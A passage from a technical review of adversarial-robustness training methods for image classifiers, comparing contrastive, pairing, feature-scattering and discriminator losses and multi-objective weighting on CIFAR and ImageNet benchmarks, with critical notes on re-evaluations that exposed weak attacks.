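Nearly all the robustness comes from the divergence. The contrastive loss alone lowers robust accuracy, and raising its weight from 1 to 4 lowers it slightly further. Adding the contrastive loss to the divergence raises clean accuracy by a point and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points. However, the AutoAttack gain is smaller than the sampling error on 1,000 images, which is about 1.5 points, and accuracy under PGD on the full test set falls by 0.3 points. Bui and colleagues' main comparison is between the full method and the divergence at weight 1, which scored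 38.2% under AutoAttack. This makes the contrastive loss's contribution look three times as large as it does at equal weights.

#### Which examples to compare

Bui and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are useless. A lorry is already far from a cat, so pushing it further teaches the network little. Two cats may also be poor positives for each other if an attack has moved one towards "dog" and the other towards "frog". They therefore tried three rules that use the network's current predictions to select examples, all of which keep the anchor's perturbed copy as a positive.

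| Rule | Other positives | Negatives | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Whole class | All other classes | 76.4% | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| Hard | Whole class | Those predicted as the anchor's true class | 75.5% | 53.1% | 41.3% |
| Soft | Whole class | Those with the same predicted label as the anchor | 75.5% | 53.4% | 40.4% |
| Leaked | Those with the same predicted label as the anchor | Those with the same predicted label as the anchor | 75.5% | 53.7% | 42.0% |

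Filtering only the negatives changes little. Filtering the positives as well gives the best result and leaves only 11.3 positives and 14.3 negatives per anchor by the end of training. This rule is most fairly compared with the divergence alone at weight 2, which has almost the same clean accuracy. Over that baseline, it gains 0.7 points under PGD and 2.0 points under AutoAttack, again on 1,000 images.

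It's unclear whether this gain comes from choosing more relevant examples. With fewer positives, the anchor's own perturbed copy makes up about an eleventh of the average instead of a twenty-sixth, so the rule also puts more weight on matching each image with its own copy. Bui and colleagues don't test the two effects separately.

Bui and colleagues tested both linear and nonlinear projection heads. Computing the contrastive loss after one extra linear layer, as Hotegni and Peitz also do, raised clean accuracy by about one percentage point and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points. A two-layer head with a nonlinearity lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about one point. Bui and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear head can make its own output compact while leaving the features the classifier uses more spread out.

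#### Does the ratio of distances explain the gains?

Bui and colleagues attribute robustness to a low ratio of within-class to between-class distance, measured across clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.64 for adversarial training, 0.63 for an earlier compactness method of theirs, 0.49 for the contrastive method with global selection and 0.48 with the leaked rule. Accuracy under PGD rose in the same order, from 48.1% to 51.5%, 52.7% and 53.7%. But the gains weren't proportional to the falls in the ratio. The largest gain, 3.4 points, came with a fall of 0.01, while a fall of 0.14 came with a gain of only 1.2 points. As with the very compact features of Adv-DPNP, making the classes more compact added little once the network had been trained on perturbed images.

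### The adversarial training graph

If an image's own perturbed copy matters more than the rest of its class, it should have its own weight. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability*, provide one. They describe the training set as a graph in which every clean image and every perturbed copy is a node, and every pair of nodes has one of three kinds of link:

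- A positive link with weight η₁ joins an image to its own perturbed copy.
- A positive link with weight η₂ joins any other two nodes of the same class.
- A negative link joins two nodes of different classes.

Each training step uses only the part of the graph that covers the current batch. For image i, the loss on the graph is

−(1/|P(i)|) · [ η₁ log s(x_i, x′_i) + η₂ Σ_j log s(x_i, x_j) ]

where j runs over the other nodes of the same class, and s is exp(cosine) divided by the sum of exp(cosine) over all the nodes linked to i. Negative links appear only in that sum. This is the supervised contrastive loss with a temperature of 1 and a separate weight for the perturbed copy. Training adds it to the cross-entropy on perturbed images, with a small weight of between 0.01 and 0.5.

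With η₂ fixed at 1, robust accuracy rose with small increases in η₁, then fell as η₁ increased further. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that comparing each image with other images helps in a way that matching it with its copy doesn't.

They tested an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the full AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean, without graph loss | Clean, with it | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
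|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27% | 83.74% | 46.30% | 48.03% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 81.88% | 47.95% | 48.66% |
| MART | 83.07% | 82.79% | 47.93% | 48.39% |

The gain of 1.7 points over plain adversarial training is larger than the sampling error of about half a point, but the gains over TRADES and MART are close to that error. Both methods already match the predictions for clean and perturbed images, so the graph loss may partly duplicate them. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the gains under AutoAttack were 1.8 points each for adversarial training and TRADES and 1.2 points for MART.

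Li, Liu and colleagues used performance on held-out images to decide when to stop training each network, including the baselines. This matters because adversarially trained networks tend to overfit when trained too long. Mao and colleagues don't describe such a control. They stopped training their triplet network 5,000 steps after a cut in the learning rate, so some of its 3.4-point lead may come from its stopping point.

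The improvement over plain adversarial training seems to contradict Bui and colleagues' finding that a contrastive loss without a divergence term lowers robustness. But Bui and colleagues gave their loss more weight, used a temperature of 0.07 and treated the perturbed copy like any other positive. At the graph loss's temperature of 1, the near and far negatives in the earlier example would have shares of 23% and 16%, so the graph loss hardly concentrates on close negatives. No experiment shows which of these differences matters.

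### Contrastive losses without full adversarial training

Two recent methods apply the supervised contrastive loss in settings where standard adversarial training is absent or impractical.

Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, replace adversarial training with a supervised contrastive loss. They train an 18-layer network on clean CIFAR-100 images, weighting the contrastive and cross-entropy losses equally. A second version penalises positive pairs whose cosine similarity is below 0.5 and negative pairs whose cosine similarity is above 0.1. They report results only for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single gradient step.

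Even against that attack, the gains are less than one percentage point. At a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one, the contrastive loss raised accuracy from 19.7% to 20.4%. At 0.02, the version with margins raised it from 12.0% to 12.6%. Adding the contrastive loss only after ordinary training lowered accuracy from 8.2% to 7.1% at a budget of 0.03. Since Bui and colleagues' network without adversarial training had no accuracy left under PGD, these networks would probably do no better against a stronger attack.

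The other method works on distilled datasets, which compress a training set into a few synthetic images per class so that a network can learn from them quickly. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds robustness into the synthetic images. Earlier work matched the average features of a class's clean images with those of its perturbed ones. The paper replaces this with a contrastive loss that has the same positives as Bui and colleagues' global rule and draws the closest negatives from a store of recent features for each class. A curriculum also presents the images in order of difficulty, starting with those that an attack brings closest to a wrong label.

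With 10 synthetic images per class on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 2/255, the contrastive loss alone raised the average accuracy over several attacks from 24.81% to 26.04%. The curriculum alone raised it to 26.73%, and using both raised it to 28.41%.

Most of these attacks are weaker than AutoAttack. Li, Ma and colleagues report AutoAttack results separately in an appendix, where they cite a later adaptive version instead of Croce and Hein's original. The next table, again with 10 images per class on CIFAR-10, compares their method with D⁴M, which generates its images with a diffusion model, and ROME, which matches average features.

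| Method | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D⁴M | 48.16% | 20.14% | 18.51% | 32.19% |
| ROME | 47.94% | 24.01% | 16.10% | 28.89% |
| Contrastive loss and curriculum | 48.31% | 29.12% | 18.95% | 30.56% |

The contrastive method leads D⁴M by nine points under PGD, but under AutoAttack it leads by less than half a point at 2/255 and trails at 1/255. Across the CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet results, it never beats the best rival by as much as two points under AutoAttack, and in some settings a rival does better. At the usual budget of 8/255, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class is 0.88% even under PGD. The contrastive loss may help a little here, but much less than the main results suggest.

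### Pretraining without labels

Contrastive learning originally needed no labels. The label-free loss has the same form as the supervised one, but the anchor's only positive is another copy of the same picture, and everything else in the batch is a negative. The loss therefore pushes apart the features of two different cat pictures. In a balanced 10-class dataset, about one negative in ten shares the anchor's class. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) bounds the difference between this loss and a version that takes its negatives only from other classes. Neither version directly pulls different images of a class together. In adversarial pretraining without labels, the second copy is perturbed. Since there is no label to attack, some methods choose the perturbation that most raises the contrastive loss. The encoder learns to recognise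 each picture despite its perturbation. Labels are used only afterwards, to train a classifier on the features or fine-tune the whole network.

Published results conflict on whether one such method, RoCL, improves robustness. Bui and colleagues quote its published figures for a 50-layer network with adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which are 82.7% clean accuracy and 50.6% under PGD. Their own adversarially trained 50-layer network scored 82.2% and 48.6%, so the pretraining seems to help. Li, Liu and colleagues report the opposite for an 18-layer network under AutoAttack, with 40.12% for RoCL plus adversarial fine-tuning and 46.30% for plain adversarial training. Clean accuracy was also four points lower with RoCL.

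Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025), in *C-LEAD*, pair each image with two perturbed copies. One comes from PGD and the other from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that produces a wrong label. After pretraining, they freeze the encoder and train only a linear layer on CIFAR-10 labels. Their 50-layer network scored 68.67% under PGD at a budget of 0.03 and 59.85% under Carlini–Wagner. These would be remarkable figures for robust accuracy, but the tests didn't include AutoAttack, and there are several reasons to doubt them:

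- Before the contrastive pretraining, the same network kept 15.59% under PGD. Ordinary networks normally keep about 0% at this budget, so the attack was probably weak.
- After pretraining, the one-step FGSM attack was stronger than PGD on all three networks tested, leaving the 50-layer one at 55.28%. Before pretraining, PGD had been the stronger attack on all three. This reversal is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking.
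- Raising the budget from 0.03 to 0.08 lowered the 34-layer network's accuracy under PGD only from 61.01% to 58.60%, although the larger budget gives the attacker far more room.

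## Matching an input with its own perturbed copy

In Bui and colleagues' tests of contrastive losses, nearly all the extra robustness came from a term that matched the predictions for each image x and its perturbed copy x′. A pairing loss penalises only the difference between these two predictions and does not use other images of the class.

### What a pairing loss compares

The simplest version compares logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, add this term to the cross-entropy:

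λ · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where z(x) is the vector of logits and λ is a weight. They point out that adversarial training gives x and x′ the same label, but gives the network no sign that x′ is more like x than like any other picture of the class.

Pairing logits is less strict than pairing features. Each logit is an inner product w_k · f(x), so moving the feature vector at right angles to every weight vector changes no logit. With 512 features and ten classes, there are at least 502 independent directions of this kind. Pairing features penalises movement in those directions too, although such movement can't change the predicted label.

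TRADES is even less strict because it compares probabilities. Adding 5 to all ten of the perturbed copy's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the divergence stays at zero, but the squared distance between the two sets of logits rises to 250.

A squared distance also offers the network a shortcut. Dividing every logit by 10 cuts the pairing loss a hundredfold without changing any label. The cross-entropy resists this, because small logits mean low confidence. Comparing directions removes the shortcut altogether:

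1 − cos( f(x), f(x′) )

Cosine distance ignores the length of the feature vectors. If an attack moves the features from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the cosine distance is zero even though the features have moved by 5.

The clean image can also be passed through a second network. *D2R* (2025) compares a guide network's output for the clean image with the trained network's output for the perturbed one, using both a squared distance and a Kullback–Leibler divergence. FARE, the text-free method for CLIP, makes a similar comparison between features.

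Finally, a loss can compare whole sets of features, requiring only that the features of the perturbed images as a group resemble those of the clean images as a group. This is a much weaker constraint than matching each perturbed image to its own clean copy.

### A two-class sketch

Suppose the encoder produces a single number. The cat prototype is at −5 and the dog prototype is at +5, and the head classifies anything above 0 as a dog. The prototypes are D = 10 apart, so the safety condition is r + s < 5, where r is the spread of the class and s is how far an attack can move the features. Two cat pictures are at −8 and −2, and an attack can move either by 6.

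| Loss | Clean features | r | s | Features after the attack | Cats still labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −8 and −2 | 3 | 6 | −2 and +4 | One |
| Same-class pull | −5 and −5 | 0 | 6 | +1 and +1 | None |
| Pairing | −8 and −2 | 3 | 1 | −7 and −1 | Both |
| Both losses | −5 and −5 | 0 | 1 | −4 and −4 | Both |

The same-class pull makes matters worse here because it moves the one safe cat towards the boundary. The pull term, (f(x) + 5)², doesn't contain x′, so s stays at 6. The pairing term, (f(x) − f(x′))², doesn't contain the prototype or the other cat, so it can reach zero wherever the cats lie, even if a cat and its perturbed copy are both at +3. Pairing therefore also needs a classification loss, as centre loss does.

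In practice, the pairing loss compares an input only with the perturbed copy that the training attack finds. If a weak attack moves the second cat from −2 to −1 while a stronger one could move it to +4, the loss measures a displacement of 1, although the true s is 6. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the encoder less sensitive or by making the attack's search fail.

### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

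Kannan and colleagues' main claim was about ImageNet, where earlier defences had almost no accuracy under multi-step attacks. They trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, using 53 GPUs for about six days. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR. They used attacks targeted at particular wrong classes, because mistaking one breed of dog for a similar one is a poor measure of robustness.

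The best earlier defence in the comparison kept 1.5% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training on the mixture kept 3.9%, and adding logit pairing raised that to 27.9%, with a clean accuracy of 72%. All the attacks used 10 steps or fewer.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinary network also had roughly zero accuracy at this perturbation budget, so pairing had only slowed the attack.

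Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased models. The re-evaluation therefore refutes the robustness of the released model but does not check the 27.9% figure.

#### Does any robustness remain?

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also noted that the released model was trained with cross-entropy on clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended the mixture. Mosbach and colleagues trained models with the missing combinations and attacked them with 400 larger PGD steps from 100 random starting points. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images at a budget of 16/255. The attacks were untargeted on CIFAR-10 and targeted on Tiny-ImageNet.

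| Images in the cross-entropy | Pairing | CIFAR-10, 10 steps | CIFAR-10, strongest attack | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 steps | Tiny-ImageNet, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Clean | Yes | 23.6% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Half perturbed | No | 18.6% | 7.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half perturbed | Yes | 21.8% | 10.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| All perturbed | No | 16.0% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
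| All perturbed | Yes | 19.0% | 6.4% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

Pairing adds three to four points when the model is trained on the mixture, but gives no measurable gain when it is trained on perturbed images alone. With perturbed images alone, pairing also lowered clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by four points.

The second row tests pairing most directly, because the perturbed copies are used only in the pairing term. On CIFAR-10, as the sketch would suggest, that term alone gave as much robustness as adversarial training, but on Tiny-ImageNet it gave almost none. Mosbach and colleagues also warn that some of the remaining gains may appear only because the attack is still too weak.

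#### Why the loss had looked effective

Both re-evaluations plotted the cross-entropy loss around individual images. After logit pairing, the loss surface was often bumpy, with a region of low loss close to the image. PGD with a few small steps stops at the nearest local maximum, even though the loss is higher elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Using larger steps and many starting points gets past these local maxima.

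The clearest evidence comes from clean logit pairing, which Kannan and colleagues introduced as a control. It matches the logits of two random clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Because it involves no perturbed copy, there is no obvious reason why it should limit s. Yet on photographs of house numbers it kept 39.1% accuracy under PGD, against 44.4% for adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues found that the same loss kept 62.4% accuracy on handwritten digits under a standard attack, but only 4.1% after 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

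Kannan and colleagues' own Tiny-ImageNet model failed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under a 10-step attack to 10.0% under an attack with 400 larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts.

### Feature scattering

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) uses the distance between clean and perturbed features to generate perturbations, rather than penalising that distance directly. An ordinary training attack pushes each image towards the nearest decision boundary. Zhang and Wang argue that this neglects other useful directions and can leak the label, because a network may learn to infer the class from the perturbation. Their attack uses no labels and perturbs all the images in a batch jointly.

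It does so with an optimal-transport distance, the lowest total cost of turning one set of points into another. For a batch of n images, the distance is

min_T Σ_i Σ_j T_ij · [ 1 − cos( f(x_i), f(x′_j) ) ]

where f here is the network's output just before the softmax. T_ij is the amount of clean image i assigned to perturbed image j, and each image has a total weight of 1/n to assign or receive. One training step works as follows:

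1. Each perturbed copy starts at a random point within the budget.
2. An approximate solver finds the cheapest assignment T between the clean and perturbed images.
3. The attack takes one step, as large as the whole budget, in the direction that raises the transport distance.
4. Training lowers the cross-entropy on the perturbed images. The target probability is only about one half for the right class, and the wrong classes share the rest.

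The assignment may match an image with another image's perturbed copy. Suppose an attack gives a cat the features of a clean dog and the dog the features of the clean cat. Both images have moved far from their own clean features, but the transport distance is zero because T assigns each clean image to the other's copy. The attack is therefore rewarded for pushing the batch into places where no clean image lies, but not for swapping features between classes. Su and colleagues observed such jumps from one class's cluster to another in successful attacks.

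On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang reported 90.0% clean accuracy and 68.6% under 100-step PGD, compared with 44.8% for adversarial training. Their strongest attack, which replaces the cross-entropy loss with the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest incorrect one, reduced accuracy to 60.6%. When they matched each image only with its own copy, accuracy under this attack was 50.6%, so the joint assignment seemed to add ten points.

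In one of their control experiments, a network trained on random perturbations kept 18.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD, down from 29.9% under 20 steps. This should have raised doubts, because Zhang, Xing and colleagues found that training on random noise normally gives almost no resistance to PGD. The attack was probably too weak for networks trained with these softened labels.

#### The re-test

Croce and Hein re-tested the network with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. As before, "plain adversarial training" refers to the network of Mądry and colleagues.

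| Test | Feature scattering | Plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.98% | 87.14% |
| Published robust accuracy | 60.6% | 47.04% |
| APGD-CE | 64.42% | 44.75% |
| Untargeted APGD-DLR | 48.96% | 46.03% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 37.29% | 44.28% |
| Targeted FAB | 38.48% | 44.75% |
| Square | 59.12% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% | 44.04% |

Feature scattering's robust accuracy fell by 24 points, from well above that of plain adversarial training to seven points below it. It still gives a network real robustness, unlike the centre losses without adversarial training. But compared with plain adversarial training, it gives up robustness for almost three points of clean accuracy rather than improving both.

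Switching from the untargeted to the targeted attack on logit differences lowers accuracy by 11.7 points here, compared with 1.8 for plain adversarial training. The softened labels may be responsible. They train the network to give all nine wrong classes the same probability, so an untargeted attack has no clear class to move toward, and its gradient can combine conflicting directions. No experiment isolates this effect. If it is real, it would also cast doubt on the ten-point advantage of joint assignment, which Zhang and Wang measured with untargeted attacks.

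### Matching distributions with a discriminator

A second small network, called a discriminator, can replace an explicit distance between two sets of features. In *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021) train a discriminator to classify feature vectors as coming from clean or perturbed images. The discriminator learns to lower its classification error, but training reverses the sign of the gradient passed back to the encoder, so the encoder learns to raise that error. This pushes the encoder toward features that the discriminator can classify no better than chance. Levi and colleagues report gains in both clean and robust accuracy, including under AutoAttack.

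But matching the two sets as wholes, like minimizing the transport distance, does not detect swaps between classes. If every cat in a balanced dataset traded features with a dog, every predicted label would be wrong, yet even a perfect discriminator could do no better than chance at telling the two sets apart. The classification loss alone has to prevent such swaps.

#### Adding the class

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Push Stricter to Decide Better*, close this gap by having the discriminator name the class as well. With K classes it has 2K outputs, such as "clean cat" and "perturbed cat", which makes 20 on CIFAR-10. Each training step has three parts:

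1. PGD makes a perturbed copy of every image.
2. The discriminator learns to assign clean and perturbed features to their correct outputs, while the encoder stays fixed.
3. The classifier learns from the cross-entropy on the perturbed copies plus λ times the term −log P(clean, y | f(x′)).

The last term is small only if the discriminator classifies the features of a perturbed cat as those of a clean cat, so features that resemble a clean dog's no longer make it small. The term still doesn't tie x′ to its own original, so it lies between pairing and the same-class pull. It also uses the clean features only through the discriminator, so it moves the perturbed features towards the clean ones without directly pulling the clean ones towards them.

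Yin and colleagues tested both kinds of discriminator on a wide 34-layer network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.23% | 32.36% | 60.29% | 12.60% |
| Logit pairing | 86.45% | 44.96% | 59.65% | 22.60% |
| TRADES | 85.05% | 46.17% | 62.37% | 22.24% |
| Discriminator without classes | 89.75% | 49.85% | 60.77% | 23.51% |
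| Discriminator with classes | 86.51% | 52.13% | 62.58% | 27.87% |

Adding the class raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.8 on CIFAR-100. The larger benefit on CIFAR-100 makes sense, because with 100 classes there are many more ways for features to end up in the wrong class without disturbing the overall distribution. However, a term that rewards recognisable classes is also a second classification loss. A fair control would replace the discriminator with an ordinary second classifier, but Yin and colleagues don't report one.

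The gains over adversarial training are much less believable. The adversarial training baseline scored 48.93% under 20-step PGD and 32.36% under AutoAttack, a drop of more than 16 points, whereas Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues found a drop of about 4.5 points for the same kind of training. A fault in the baseline would explain most of the 20-point lead. Yin and colleagues also give two figures for the clean accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10, 82.64% and 85.05%. The comparison between their two discriminators is more reliable because it doesn't depend on either baseline.

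### Pairing since 2024

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, return to pairing individual images. They start with the cross-entropy on clean and perturbed images, add the cosine distance between the features of each pair, and then make two changes. First, the distance term treats the clean features as fixed, because pulling them towards the perturbed ones can work against classification. Second, clean and perturbed images go through separate normalisation layers during training. These layers rescale activations by the average and spread of a batch, and they work poorly when a batch mixes the two kinds of image.

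| Network and dataset | Simple pairing, clean | Simple pairing, AutoAttack | With both changes, clean | With both changes, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 82.93% | 46.50% | 85.51% | 49.30% |
| Wide 34 layers, CIFAR-10 | 86.25% | 41.17% | 88.27% | 47.98% |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-100 | 60.23% | 19.66% | 67.04% | 22.25% |
| Wide 34 layers, CIFAR-100 | 61.70% | 20.72% | 67.87% | 24.46% |

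Both changes together improve clean and robust accuracy in all four cases, so it matters considerably how a method applies the pairing. It is less certain whether pairing works better than other methods. On CIFAR-10, Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues' 18-layer TRADES network was about as robust as the paired network, but its clean accuracy was four points lower. On CIFAR-100, their adversarially trained network was nearly three points more robust than the paired one, but its clean accuracy was nine points lower. The two groups used different training settings, so these comparisons are rough.

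Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, question whether an input's features should stay the same when it is perturbed. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and identified the images that an attack could already get misclassified with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening or removing the training perturbations on these images barely changed the network's robustness, and a suitably reduced perturbation raised clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images badly reduced robustness. Training for full resistance on images close to a decision boundary therefore seems to lower clean accuracy while adding little robustness.

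They propose that a network's internal activations h should change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the label stays the same:

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · ( h(x′) − h(x) )

Here Δ is the full perturbation x′ − x, and μ runs from 0 to 1. This requirement is looser than pairing but consistent with it, since both sides are zero when the features never change.

During training, Wang and colleagues make two randomly altered versions of an image, a and b, and perturb each to get a′ and b′. The loss compares the prediction for a blend of the perturbed versions, λa′ + (1 − λ)b′, with the same blend of the predictions for a and b. When λ = 1, this reduces to ordinary pairing, which compares the prediction for a′ with the prediction for a. Wang and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 newer ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

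## Combining the objectives

Most of the methods so far train on a weighted sum of several losses, with fixed weights. Adv-DPNP on CIFAR-10, for example, gives a weight of 0.1 to the pull towards the prototype and 2 to the divergence between clean and perturbed predictions. The weights determine how large an increase in one loss is worth a given decrease in another. But some trade-offs can't be reached with any choice of weights, and during training, an update that lowers one loss can raise another.

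### Weighted sums and trade-offs

For two losses L₁ and L₂, the weighted sum is

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂

with positive weights w₁ and w₂. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other available network has a lower value of one loss without a higher value of the other. Suppose training could produce three networks:

- Network A has losses of 1 and 9.
- Network B has losses of 6 and 6.
- Network C has losses of 9 and 1.

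All three are Pareto-optimal, and someone who needs both losses below 7 has to pick B. But B never has the lowest weighted sum of the losses. If the weights add up to 1, B always scores 6. With equal weights, A and C score 5 each, and any other weights bring one of them below 5.

On a graph with one loss on each axis, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum slides this line towards the origin until it touches the last available point. If the trade-off curve is convex, bulging towards the origin, each point on it minimises the sum for some choice of weights. B lies in a dent between A and C, so A or C has a smaller sum than B whatever the weights. Ustun (2014), in *Interactive Reference Point Procedure Based on the Conic Scalarizing Function*, calls such points unsupported. The losses of a neural network are not convex functions of its parameters,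 so the trade-off curve may have dents.

TRADES is itself a weighted sum, and the results of Zhang and colleagues for three values of β show no dent in the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. The network at β = 1 had a clean accuracy of 87.01% and a robust accuracy of 44.68%. At the same clean accuracy, a straight line between the networks at β = 0.1 and β = 5 gives a robust accuracy of about 37%. This is weak evidence because a weighted sum skips any dent that does exist.

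### Conic scalarization

Scalarization means turning several objectives into one number to minimise. The conic method, which Kasimbeyli, Kamisli Ozturk and colleagues (2015), in *Conic Scalarization Method in Multiobjective Optimization and Relations with Other Scalarization Methods*, describe in its general form, can reach unsupported points. It minimises

Σ_i w_i (L_i − a_i) + α Σ_i |L_i − a_i|

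where a_i is a reference value for loss i, chosen by the user, and α is at least zero and smaller than every weight. The absolute values make the weights depend on which side of the reference a loss falls. A loss above its reference value counts with weight w_i + α, and one below it with weight w_i − α. Falling short of the reference therefore costs more than beating it by the same amount earns.

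If the reference values in the example are both 6, the weights are both 0.5 and α = 0.4, network B matches the reference exactly and scores 0. Network A is better than the first reference value by 5, which lowers its score by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, but worse than the second by 3, which raises its score by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. A therefore scores 2.2, as does C, and the method selects B because it has the lowest score.

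This works only if the reference lies among the values that the losses can take and α is large enough, which here means above 0.125. With reference values of zero, every loss is above its reference, so the absolute values have no effect and the method becomes a weighted sum with weights w_i + α. The scores are then 9 for A and C and 10.8 for B, so B loses again. Ustun proves that the method becomes a weighted sum for any reference at or below the lowest values that the losses reach among Pareto-optimal solutions. Kasimbeyli and colleagues make the same point and recommend solving the problem for several values of α between zero and the smallest weight, since each can lead to a different solution.

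### When gradients conflict

Another problem with a weighted sum is that a training step against the summed gradient lowers the sum, but not necessarily each loss. Each loss has its own gradient with respect to the network's weights, and two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, meaning the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient is (4, 0) for loss A and (−1, 1) for loss B. The inner product of the gradients is −4, and the angle between them is 135 degrees. Their sum is (3, 1), so a small step of size η changes the weights by −η(3, 1). Loss A falls by 12η, but loss B rises by 2η because loss A has the larger gradient.

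Other combinations lower both losses. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. In the example, these are 3/13 for A and 10/13 for B. The combined gradient is (2/13, 10/13), and both losses fall by about 0.62η. If the shortest combined gradient has length zero, the network is at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step lowers every loss. MGDA stops at any such point, so the user can't control where on the trade-off curve the network ends up.

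Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images can produce such conflicts even without a feature objective. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) shows this with a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten ones from twos, with clean and adversarial losses weighted equally. As the perturbation budget rose from 0.05 to 0.3, the two gradients conflicted more, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. A larger budget also makes the task harder, so the experiment doesn't show whether the conflict caused the loss of accuracy.

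### Pairing against classification

Waseda and colleagues developed the changes to feature pairing described in the previous section by studying gradient conflict. They compared the gradient of the pairing loss with that of the classification losses while training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. With simple pairing, the cosine between the two gradients stayed near zero, and the gradients conflicted for more than 40% of the network's parameters. In a second experiment, the proportion was about half, regardless of batch size.

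These figures suggest that simple pairing is unrelated to classification rather than in conflict with it. Two unrelated gradients also have a cosine near zero and disagree in sign about half the time.

Waseda and colleagues split the pairing loss into two parts. One pulls the perturbed features towards the clean ones, which are held fixed. The other pulls the clean features towards the perturbed ones, which are held fixed instead. Training on the second part alone produced strong conflict with classification, while training on the first alone removed the conflict.

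A one-number encoder suggests why the two halves behave so differently. Let f(x) = wx with w = 1, and let an attack change an input from 10 to 11, which pushes the feature upwards, towards the wrong class. With half the squared distance as the loss and a step size of 0.01, one training step has these effects:

| What the loss pulls | New w | Clean feature | Perturbed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 10.0 | 11.00 |
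| Perturbed feature only | 0.89 | 8.9 | 9.79 |
| Clean feature only | 1.10 | 11.0 | 12.10 |
| Both | 0.99 | 9.9 | 10.89 |

The clean and perturbed inputs are nearly identical, so an update that moves one input's feature moves the other's in much the same way. Pulling the perturbed feature towards the clean one therefore moves both away from the wrong class, which also helps classification, while pulling the clean feature towards the perturbed one moves both towards the wrong class. These effects nearly cancel in the full loss, which is consistent with the cosine near zero.

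#### What removing the conflict achieved

The next table separates the two changes for the 18-layer network. The cosine is the average between the pairing and classification gradients.

| Change to simple pairing | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Cosine | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 | 60.23% | 19.66% | 0.00 |
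| Clean features fixed | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 | 61.55% | 20.15% | 0.58 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 | 62.41% | 22.45% | −0.03 |
| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 | 67.04% | 22.25% | 0.40 |

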